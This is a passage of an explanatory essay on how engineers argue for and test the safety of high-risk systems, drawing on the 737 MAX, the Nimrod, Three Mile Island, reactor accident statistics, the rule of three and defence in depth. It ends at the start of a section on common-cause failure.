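Boeing understated a hazard in the 737 MAX before the aircraft had carried any passengers, so a run of lucky flights was not the cause. The MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

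A 2020 investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the problem to an early classification. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this rating allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the activation and correct it within seconds. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took much longer to react in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful without thoroughly reconsidering the classification.

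In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down while other alarms distracted the crew, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The FAA reminded pilots of the correct procedure and made its own estimate of the risk. It predicted further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed the software, but let the 737 MAX keep flying in the meantime. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

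The FAA's decision had some logic. If a fleet will fly for decades, only a small share of the predicted crashes should fall within the few months that a repair takes. But the prediction depended on an assumption about how often pilots would cope with a false activation, which the Lion Air crash had just put in doubt. The earlier estimate had failed, and the FAA used a revised version of it to decide how long the fleet could wait for the repair.

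### A safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably leaked onto a pipe that carried very hot air and had run next to a fuel tank for decades.

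The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 with a Ministry of Defence team and with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. The analysts left many hazards open or unclassified, and they rated the fire hazard as improbable in the compartment where the fire probably began. A hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in 2004, but this did not lead anyone to question the conclusion.

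The Nimrod's thirty years of flying showed that it was not likely to catch fire on any given day, and provided much more evidence than the Shuttle's record ever did. But those years could not show that a particular pipe was safe beside a particular tank, especially in an ageing aircraft that the RAF had modified over time and now refuelled in the air more often. The safety case was the only time anyone was supposed to examine the pipe without assuming it was safe.

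Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short and easy to understand, so that the people who wrote and read them would think about what could go wrong.

### Building a case by trying to break it

Nancy Leveson, who reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents, argued in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that asking even careful engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook the rest. A team asked to prove a system safe will usually find some supporting evidence. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could hurt someone. Leveson also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

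Her criticism fits the Nimrod well. It also fits the seals, where officials under pressure to fly treated the damage to a ring as evidence of a safety factor. Companies still have reason to write their arguments down, because without a written case, an outsider such as Haddon-Cave would have found it much harder to identify which assumption had failed. A hazard analysis can also suffer from the same bias, as when AECL's engineers left programming errors out of theirs for the Therac-25.

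Defenders of safety cases answer that the people who write one should try to refute it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, engineers write down every reason they can think of why a step in the argument might be false. They then investigate each doubt and record it with their answer, so that a reviewer can judge whether the answer is good enough. One such doubt about the Nimrod might have been that its thirty years of service included very little refuelling in the air, and one about the Shuttle's seals might have been that nobody had tested them at 29°F.

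This is a clear improvement, but it changes the document more easily than it changes the motives of the people writing it. A company that wants approval can fill a safety case with weak doubts and answer them all. Much depends on who challenges the safety case, and on whether finding a fault helps or harms that person's career.

Feynman judged that the Shuttle programme checked its flight software well, and he saw none of the slipping standards there that he had found in the boosters and engines. A group independent of the programmers tested the software as a suspicious customer would. When the testers found an error, which had happened only about six times, the programme treated it as very serious and traced how it had arisen. Management had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they no longer seemed necessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

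## What testing and past operation can prove

The managers who wanted to cut back the Shuttle's software tests could cite a good record. How much such a record proves depends on how long it is and how small it is meant to show the risk to be. For the smallest risks, no practical amount of testing is enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have allowed such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

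(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can say, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below 1 in 100.

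The 24 safe Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident showed, with 95% confidence, that the risk of losing a Shuttle was below about 12% per flight. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

The rule works for hours as well as for separate trials:

| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one system running non-stop | With 1,000 systems |
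|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row shows aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. One failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If engineers then repaired the fault, the system would be different and, strictly speaking, the earlier hours would no longer count.

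In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, gave a more memorable version of the limit. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. This assumes that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, which makes the chance of another s failure-free hours t/(t + s), or one half when s equals t. Other ways of expressing ignorance can raise that chance to about 70%, which hardly helps someone who needs a billion failure-free hours.

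All of this depends on the tests resembling real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that this is hard to achieve even for a target of 10⁻³, because testers have to reproduce the real environment, draw their tests at random from the conditions of actual use, and judge every result correctly. The fault behind the Therac-25 deaths in Texas appeared only when operators typed quickly, so testers who typed slowly could have added thousands of hours without finding it.

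### Attempts to get round the limit

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, concludes that there is no practical way to measure whether software such as flight controls is reliable enough. Software does not wear out, and its answer to a given input is either right or wrong, so its failures look random only because its inputs do. If a program handles ten inputs a second and its probability of failing in a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹, it can give only about three wrong answers in 10¹⁵ inputs. At that rate, the first failure would take on average over a million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

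Engineers can instead try to extrapolate from the improvement they see as they test a program and remove each bug they find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

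Testing faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years of testing at ten inputs a second, and one that receives one input a day would need 16 months. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. The impossibility therefore doesn't apply to every system. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard that doesn't require them to do so.

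A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But independence is hard to test because joint failures are so rare. Suppose two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would understate the risk of one by a factor of more than 300.

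### What can add confidence

Testing proves so little in these calculations because they leave out prior knowledge of the system, and engineers usually know a good deal about what they have built. They have examined the design, perhaps proved that parts of it meet their specifications, and may have seen nearly identical systems in service. A proof is especially useful because it can cover every input, while a test covers only one.

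Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way of combining this knowledge with testing. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no relevant faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for about another 10n hours without failing. Most of that confidence comes from what they believed before the test. In the worst case, where a faulty system has whatever failure rate would make it most dangerous after passing the test, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is about 3.6%, compared with up to 5% without the test. If the engineers should have been only 50% confident, the chance after the test could be as high as 40%.

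So the method depends on how well the engineers judge their own work, and they seldom get much feedback on those judgments. Still, judging whether a design has been thoroughly examined is far easier than guessing a rate of 10⁻⁹ directly.

A company can also spread the burden of proof over time. A new system may run for only 100,000 hours in total in its first year, and with the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing would cover that. The first year's experience then supports the second year's larger fleet, and each later year builds on the ones before. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this approach when a company relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence in the system from the start. Early users still bear more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is acceptable if the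 initial risk is already tolerable. They also cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if it keeps operating in the meantime. That result is an average over many faults, and the 737 MAX was an exception, since it stayed in service after its first crash and then had a second fatal one.

### The airliner record

Airliners are the best example of very low predicted failure rates that have largely held. Downer, in *Book Review*, counts 51 fatal accidents to commercial aircraft in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's traffic would produce over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. It reports a rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million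 for 2012–2016.

The figures vary by source. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives 85 accidents of all kinds for 2025 in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, while IATA gives 51. But the Flight Safety Foundation reports ICAO's fatal accident rate as 0.11 per million departures, about half the rate that IATA's numbers imply. One Air India crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in ICAO's count, so one year's deaths are a poor guide to the trend.

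If an average flight lasts 90 minutes, as Bloomfield and Rushby assume, IATA's five-year rate comes to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per flight hour. That is over a hundred times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, but the limit applies to each failure condition separately, and the accident count also includes crashes not caused by equipment failure. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, considers only accidents due to technical failure and concludes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that airliners' critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures.

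The world's airlines flew about 58 million hours in 2025, assuming an average of 90 minutes a flight. At that rate, they would need about fifty years to collect the 3 billion hours that the rule of three requires for an interval that long. Nobody could have had that evidence for a new type of aircraft on the day it entered service.

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that engineers' tests and models are too limited to explain this record. Events that happen once in 10,000 hours can cause a system to fail at that rate. To make the system ten times more reliable, engineers have to understand events that are ten times rarer, and each further step makes them more likely to miss something important. Downer attributes the record to manufacturers learning from failure over decades. They investigated accidents and close calls at great expense, accepted findings of fault, and kept the basic design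 of the airliner stable, giving up attractive new materials and layouts so that past experience would still apply.

Bloomfield and Rushby give more of the credit to close examination of each design. The two explanations are hard to separate because the industry did both at once. Downer's account better explains why the record took so long to build, since early jets should have been about as safe as later ones if analysis alone had been enough.

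Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without a major change in how engineers designed and verified life-critical software. They were wrong about airliners, which came to depend on software far more while fatal accidents became rarer. They were right about what testing could prove, but a system can be extremely safe before anyone is able to show it.

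A safety record also depends on the practices that produced it, and those can decay. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing, Downer took this as a sign that the company had become less willing to make expensive choices whose benefits take decades to appear. He concedes that this is a large conclusion to draw from a small sample. IATA's figures are another reason to interpret the record with care. For accident investigations begun between 2019 and 2023, states completed only 63% of the reports in line with their obligations, and in Africa only 19%. Africa's accident rate over 2021–2025 was about fifty times North Asia's. The mix of aircraft explains part of that gap, but the gap is too wide to treat the world average as a property of the aircraft.

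### Reactor accidents compared with a prediction

Nuclear power allows a stricter comparison, because analysts published a risk estimate before most of the operating experience came in. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Since then, the cores of five power reactors have melted, at least in large part: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Counts that include smaller melts in early or experimental reactors are higher.

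Four hundred reactors running for fifty years accumulate 20,000 reactor-years, which is close enough to the world's experience for a rough comparison. Over that time, the study's figure implies one melted core. In fact, five reactors melted down in three accidents, which is a rate of about one reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one accident per 6,700.

Counting accidents is a better way to judge the estimate than counting reactors, because one wave disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. If one accident was expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. That chance falls to 4% if the true total is 15,000 reactor-years and rises to 13% if it is 25,000. These results are a reason to suspect the estimate was too low, but they don't prove it. Counting the five reactors as independent events would give 0.4%, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

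The study's defenders can also reply that it analysed two American plants and never presented its results as applying worldwide. It is fair to leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design with quite different physics. If only American reactors count, about 100 reactors over 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. The study's figure gives a 20% chance of at least one core melt in that time, and one occurred. The reply is less convincing for Fukushima, whose reactors were an American type similar to one of the two in the study, although they stood on a coast with far larger tsunamis.

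Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the historical rate may overstate the risk today. This is a better defense of present reactors than of the study, which estimated the risk of the plants as they stood in 1975.

INRAG's *Empires built on sand* describes a paper by Downer and M. V. Ramana on the "fundamental implausibility" of reactor safety assessments. The number of accidents does not justify so strong a verdict. An estimate that was too low by a factor of three to five is a poor guarantee, but it is far better than the Shuttle managers' figure. The data will not improve quickly. By the rule of three, supporting a core-melt risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 150 years of operation for a fleet of 400 reactors.

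### How to read a list of famous failures

Challenger, Castle Bravo and Fukushima appear on many lists of confident claims that failed. These lists don't also record the claims that held, because commissions of inquiry don't report on successes, such as a dam that filled without trouble.

The essay *Failures in technology forecasting* reviews cases that Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used to show that leading scientists misjudge new technology. It argues that someone looking for four bad predictions would be almost as sure to find them if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. If experts made 10,000 predictions and were right 99% of the time, 100 would still be wrong.

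The individual cases are also less clear than they look:

- In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was running one. But when someone asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Events that people rate at ten per cent ought to happen one time in ten.
- Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. His remark annoyed Leo Szilard into looking for a way to release it, and Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon.
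- Wilbur Wright is supposed to have predicted in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The source is a speech he gave in 1908, after his success, about something he had once said to his brother.

One commenter on the essay replied that the word "remote" misleads listeners whatever number the speaker had in mind. That is true of public reassurances. Isidor Rabi, who was in the room with Fermi, made a similar point when he said that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. But a quotation can't show whether an expert was overconfident unless it includes the number.

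A single accident does not prove that a low estimate of its probability was wrong. If a thousand plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, there will be one accident on average, and the analysts at the plant where it happens will look incompetent even though their estimate was right.

Selection cannot explain every failure, though, and the smaller the claimed probability of failure, the more unnoticed successes such an explanation requires. If the risk of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing one within 25 flights would be 1 in 4,000. Dismissing Challenger as the one bad case picked from many good ones would therefore require about 4,000 programmes of that length with equally sound guarantees, and there have been far fewer.

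### What a fair test would need

To test a class of guarantees fairly, researchers would have to choose the class before they knew the outcomes, for instance every core-melt estimate that a national regulator accepted between 1975 and 2000. They would need all the estimates, taken from documents of the time, each with its unit and the setting it covered. They would also have to define failure in advance, because a later change in definition can hide failures, as when NASA officials stopped counting cracks in turbine blades. They could then multiply each claimed rate by the hours or reactor-years actually run, add up the results to get the expected number of accidents, and compare that total with the number that occurred. They would have to count accidents produced at once by a single cause as one, and make a new entry for any system that engineers had rebuilt after a failure.

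A test like this can expose a badly wrong guarantee much sooner than it could confirm a correct one. If a class of systems has a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, confirming it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. If the true rate is ten times the claim, 300 million hours would probably be enough to show it, because the chance of two or more failures in that time would be 80%, compared with 4% if the claim were correct. If the true rate is a thousand times the claim, 3 million hours would be enough, because the chance of at least one failure would be 95%, compared with 0.3% if the claim were correct.

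## How layered defences are built

A company has to decide whether to run a plant before it has enough operating experience to test the plant's safety guarantee, and the argument behind that guarantee may contain a mistake. Engineers can't correct a mistake they haven't found, so they add protection that should still work if part of the argument is wrong. This approach, called defence in depth, uses successive layers of protection, each of which has to prevent or limit harm if the earlier ones fail. The IAEA lists "incomplete knowledge of accident initiation and progression" among the things defence in depth compensates for.

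Nuclear engineers have developed layered defences in the most detail. Early designers put several barriers between the radioactive material and the public. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the closed cooling circuit and the containment, a strong building that can hold pressure. But overheating can destroy one barrier after another, so engineers also added systems to protect them.

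### The five levels

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, arranges a nuclear plant's defences in five levels.

| Level | What has already failed | What the level does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Prevents faults through cautious design, good construction and trained staff |
| 2 | Prevention: the plant has left normal operation | Detects the fault and brings the plant back, for example by automatically reducing power |
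| 3 | Control: an accident that the designers planned for is under way | Starts safety systems such as emergency cooling, to protect the reactor core |
| 4 | The safety systems, or the designers' assumptions about how bad an accident could be | Limits damage to the core and protects the containment, using whatever equipment still works |
| 5 | Confinement: a significant amount of radioactive material has escaped | Protects people outside the plant through shelter, evacuation and food controls |

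The advisory group prioritises prevention because a plant usually behaves less predictably once it has left normal operation. But it still requires every level of defence. Having the other levels does not justify running a plant with one missing, level 4 does not excuse poor design at the earlier levels, and authorities must plan for evacuation even if they expect never to need it.

Layers also make failure rates easier to check. A single layer would need a failure rate too low to measure, while several independent layers can each have a moderate one. The IAEA's indicative figures from 2016 are that equipment failures should cause an accident less than once in 100 reactor-years, and that the safety systems should then fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times. If these failures are independent, the core melts at most once in 100,000 to a million reactor-years. With 400 reactors running,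 one accident in 100 reactor-years would mean four a year, so operators would soon notice if accidents were more frequent than that.

The list of accidents can still be incomplete. INSAG-10 reports that analysts had long concentrated on reactors at full power and searched less carefully for accidents during shutdown, when maintenance crews may have switched safety systems off. In some studies that included shutdown, it contributed about as much to the chance of core damage as normal running did.

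The five levels have survived later revisions. In 2012 the IAEA's design requirements added "design extension conditions", which are accidents worse than those the safety systems must handle, such as the loss of all normal and emergency AC power. Designers now have to provide equipment for these conditions instead of relying mainly on improvisation. Countries differ on whether those without a core melt belong to level 3 or level 4, but the IAEA regards this as a difference in terminology. The IAEA also requires the levels to be independent "as far as practicable". This allows some overlap, and in most reactors the same shutdown system serves levels 2 and 3.

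The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) keeps all five levels of defence for small modular reactors, even though some designers claim these reactors have about a tenth of the core damage risk of large plants. Several small reactors on one site may share a control room or a pool, and one flood or earthquake could disable them all.

### The engineer's tools

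*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, for instance by replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one, while the other three groups deal with hazards that remain.

A fail-safe device moves to a safe state when something fails. A train driver has to keep pressing the dead man's handle, so the train stops if the driver falls asleep. This works only where a safe state exists, and an aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by stopping it.

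Physical separation keeps a fire or flood from reaching every copy of a safety system. Diversity means building the copies differently, so that one design or maintenance error is less likely to disable them all.

Containment can work even if nobody foresaw how the accident would start. Berg (2008) compares it to a car's air bag, which protects the driver whatever caused the collision. Sweden's planned store for nuclear waste uses the same idea. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes a copper canister that holds the waste, surrounded by clay and placed deep in rock. This is more protection than the store needs by the usual standards of risk analysis, but the canister might fail for a reason missing from the calculations.

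### Safety margins and calculated probabilities

Engineers often express a safety margin as a safety factor. A bridge with a factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load its designers expect. Hansson, a philosopher of technology, lists five things safety factors guard against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error.

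Engineers can describe the first two with probabilities, though they often have too little data on rare cases. Suppose steel rods have an average strength of 10 tonnes with a standard deviation of 2. Two common statistical curves, the gamma and the lognormal, fit these figures equally well. Both imply that about 15% of rods would break under a load of 8 tonnes. For a load of 4 tonnes, the gamma curve gives 1 break in 21,000 rods and the lognormal gives 1 in 340,000. Engineers would have to test tens of thousands of rods to find out which curve is right.

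The other three are errors in the theory or in how people apply it. Hansson doubts that any calculation can accurately correct for the chance that it is itself wrong. A margin can help even when nobody has identified the error. If an unknown flaw reduced the rods' average strength by 30%, to 7 tonnes, most would still carry 4 tonnes. But a margin protects against an unknown cause only if that cause affects the quantity that has the margin, so stronger rods don't help if the ground gives way.

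Hansson's main example is an imaginary ship that analysts have calculated to be practically unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and that money could save far more people elsewhere. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The builders of the Titanic trusted its watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

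Critics can reply that margins chosen without probabilities lead engineers to spend money in the wrong places, because the same safety factor can give very different levels of safety. Suppose a material's strength follows a normal curve and averages twice a fixed load. It fails about once in 3.5 million cases if the standard deviation is 10% of the average strength, but about once in 20 if it is 30%. A rule that demands a factor of 2 everywhere wastes material in the first case and endangers people in the second. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project at the Technical University of Munich, looks for "hidden safety" that comes from cautious simplifications in building codes, so that engineers can balance cost and safety better.

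According to *Reliability based structural design*, a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, though engineers still use other safety concepts in practice. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments partly supports this. Suppose the ship's calculated chance of sinking is 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking. The overall chance is then about 10⁻⁵, and the lifeboats cost about $100,000 per life saved instead of $1 billion. Probabilities can therefore justify the lifeboats, as long as engineers include the chance of error.

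Those inputs are guesses, however, and the formula would justify a second set of lifeboats only if the first might fail too. Such guesses can show that a layer is worth having, but they are too rough to determine how thick a beam should be. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both methods. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, and safety factors cover dangers to which they cannot assign a meaningful probability. Engineers can also base the size of a margin on past forecasting errors, which are the basis of Shlyakhter's corrections.

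Neither method deals well with gross mistakes. If a builder leaves out the bolts, for example, raising the safety factor from 1.4 to 1.5 hardly helps. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that adjusting the safety factors in building codes mainly affects cost and serviceability, while the greatest danger to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, an accident at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tested most of these layers. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reconstructed what happened.

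1. At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, so the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water for eight minutes. Staff had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier.
2. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed.
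3. Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators cut it back within minutes, because an instrument suggested that the circuit held too much water and their training had taught them to avoid overfilling it.
4. After more than two hours, the staff closed another valve on the same pipe and stopped the leak. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.
5. That afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the containment. The pressure rose to about half of what the building was designed to bear, and the building held.

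The first three levels had failed to protect the core, though the reactor's steel vessel held the molten fuel and the containment kept in most of the radioactive material. The commission estimated that 2.4 to 13 million curies of noble gases escaped. These gases disperse and do not build up in the body. Radioactive iodine can collect in the thyroid, but only 13 to 17 curies of it escaped. The material left mainly through pipes that carried water and gas to a neighbouring building, and none broke through the containment wall. The commission put the highest dose to any member of the public at 70 millirem, less than people in the area received from natural sources in a year.

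The fifth level worked poorly. The state's governor, who received confused and conflicting advice about the danger, waited two days before advising pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. INSAG-10 describes emergency planning outside the plant and better preparation for severe accidents as extensions of defence in depth that followed from studying such accidents.

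At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had disabled several safety systems for a test, and the reactor's design allowed its power to surge. The explosion destroyed the reactor, which had no containment comparable to the one at Three Mile Island. The United Nations estimates that close to 50 million curies of iodine-131 escaped, about three million times as much as at Three Mile Island. Containment doesn't explain the whole difference, because the explosion was far more violent than anything there and might have broken a strong containment building too.

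### The Swiss cheese model

In the best-known model of how layered defences fail, the British psychologist James Reason compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished active failures, such as an operator cutting back the cooling, from latent conditions that can exist for years, such as a misleading indicator light.

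The model helps explain why accidents often have several causes, none of which would have been disastrous alone. It also shows why investigators shouldn't stop at the last person to make a mistake. At Three Mile Island, replacing the operators would have left the same indicator light and training in place.

Critics object that the model leaves out what makes the holes, how quickly they appear and whether one event can open several. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who studied aviation accidents, tried to fill part of this gap by sorting the holes into categories such as errors of skill, poor supervision and organisational pressure. Investigators can use these categories to decide what to look for, but not to predict when holes will line up.

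In 1961, a US B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which recommends layered defences for AI systems, recounts that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. If each mechanism had failed independently one time in a hundred, three of the four would have failed together only about four times in a million. But the break-up both released the bomb and defeated mechanisms that should have kept it safe. The Swiss cheese model is a useful reminder to look for holes in every layer, but it is a poor basis for multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, because one event can defeat several layers.

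### Can another layer make things worse?

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody can foresee in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Extra safety devices add parts and interactions, so they can cause new accidents. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, melting some of the fuel. At Three Mile Island, the water escaped through a relief valve, which INSAG-10 counts among the protections of level 2.

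Suppose accidents happen with frequency F, a new layer fails to stop a fraction q of them, and the layer itself causes new accidents with frequency c. The total becomes

F × q + c.

A layer that stops 99% of accidents but causes one every 100,000 years would make a plant with one accident per 1,000 years about fifty times safer, but a plant with one per ten million years about a hundred times more dangerous. Perrow's objection is therefore stronger when the original system is safer. Applying it also requires knowing the accident rate without the layer. If engineers overlook a hazard, they may underestimate that rate and reject a layer they need.

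INSAG-10 accepts part of the objection. It asks engineers to check that a change meant to improve safety doesn't reduce it elsewhere, and it recommends simpler designs and more passive features for future plants. Passive features, such as cooling by natural circulation, need no pump or command to work. Three Mile Island supports the distinction between active and passive features, since the relief valve made the accident worse and the containment limited it. Airliners' safety record is also evidence against a general rule that complexity brings more accidents.

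### Faults that stay hidden

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that when one layer fails and the others hold, nothing visible happens. People under pressure to save time or money can weaken one layer after another, each time without apparent harm, until an ordinary mistake causes an accident. At Three Mile Island, for example, the closed valves had no effect until the main pumps stopped.

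Engineers can test each layer separately to find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose three independent standby systems each fail silently about once in 20 years. If staff test and repair them every month, the chance that all three are out of action just before a test is about 1 in 14 million. If nobody tests them for 20 years, the chance rises to about 1 in 4. INSAG-10 therefore requires designers to make safety systems testable, and calls for operators to look for incidents that reveal hidden weaknesses in more than one level.

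Testing has its own risks, as the closed valves at Three Mile Island show, so INSAG-10 also calls for staff to confirm that a system works again after maintenance. Findings also have to reach people who can use them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as a similar one later did at Three Mile Island, and operators at both plants cut back the emergency cooling. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could uncover a core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

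After 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by about 2000. The drop suggests that closer monitoring reduced the faults that later layers of defence had to handle, although better equipment and new regulations probably helped too.

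In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley offered a broader reply to Perrow and Rasmussen. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations: American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a company that ran a nuclear plant. People there checked one another's work, rehearsed emergencies and treated small errors as warnings. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. These studies show that people can run dangerous, complicated systems for long periods with few accidents. They are weaker evidence that these habits caused the good safety records, because the researchers chose organisations that already had such records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had failed.

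The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had never detonated by accident, but he found many close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where somebody had wired it wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

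## Why layers of defence fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several layers of protection, as the break-up of the bomber over Goldsboro did. Even a rare common cause can be much more likely than several separate failures happening together, and the safety of the whole system then depends mostly on that common cause.

### Adding identical channels

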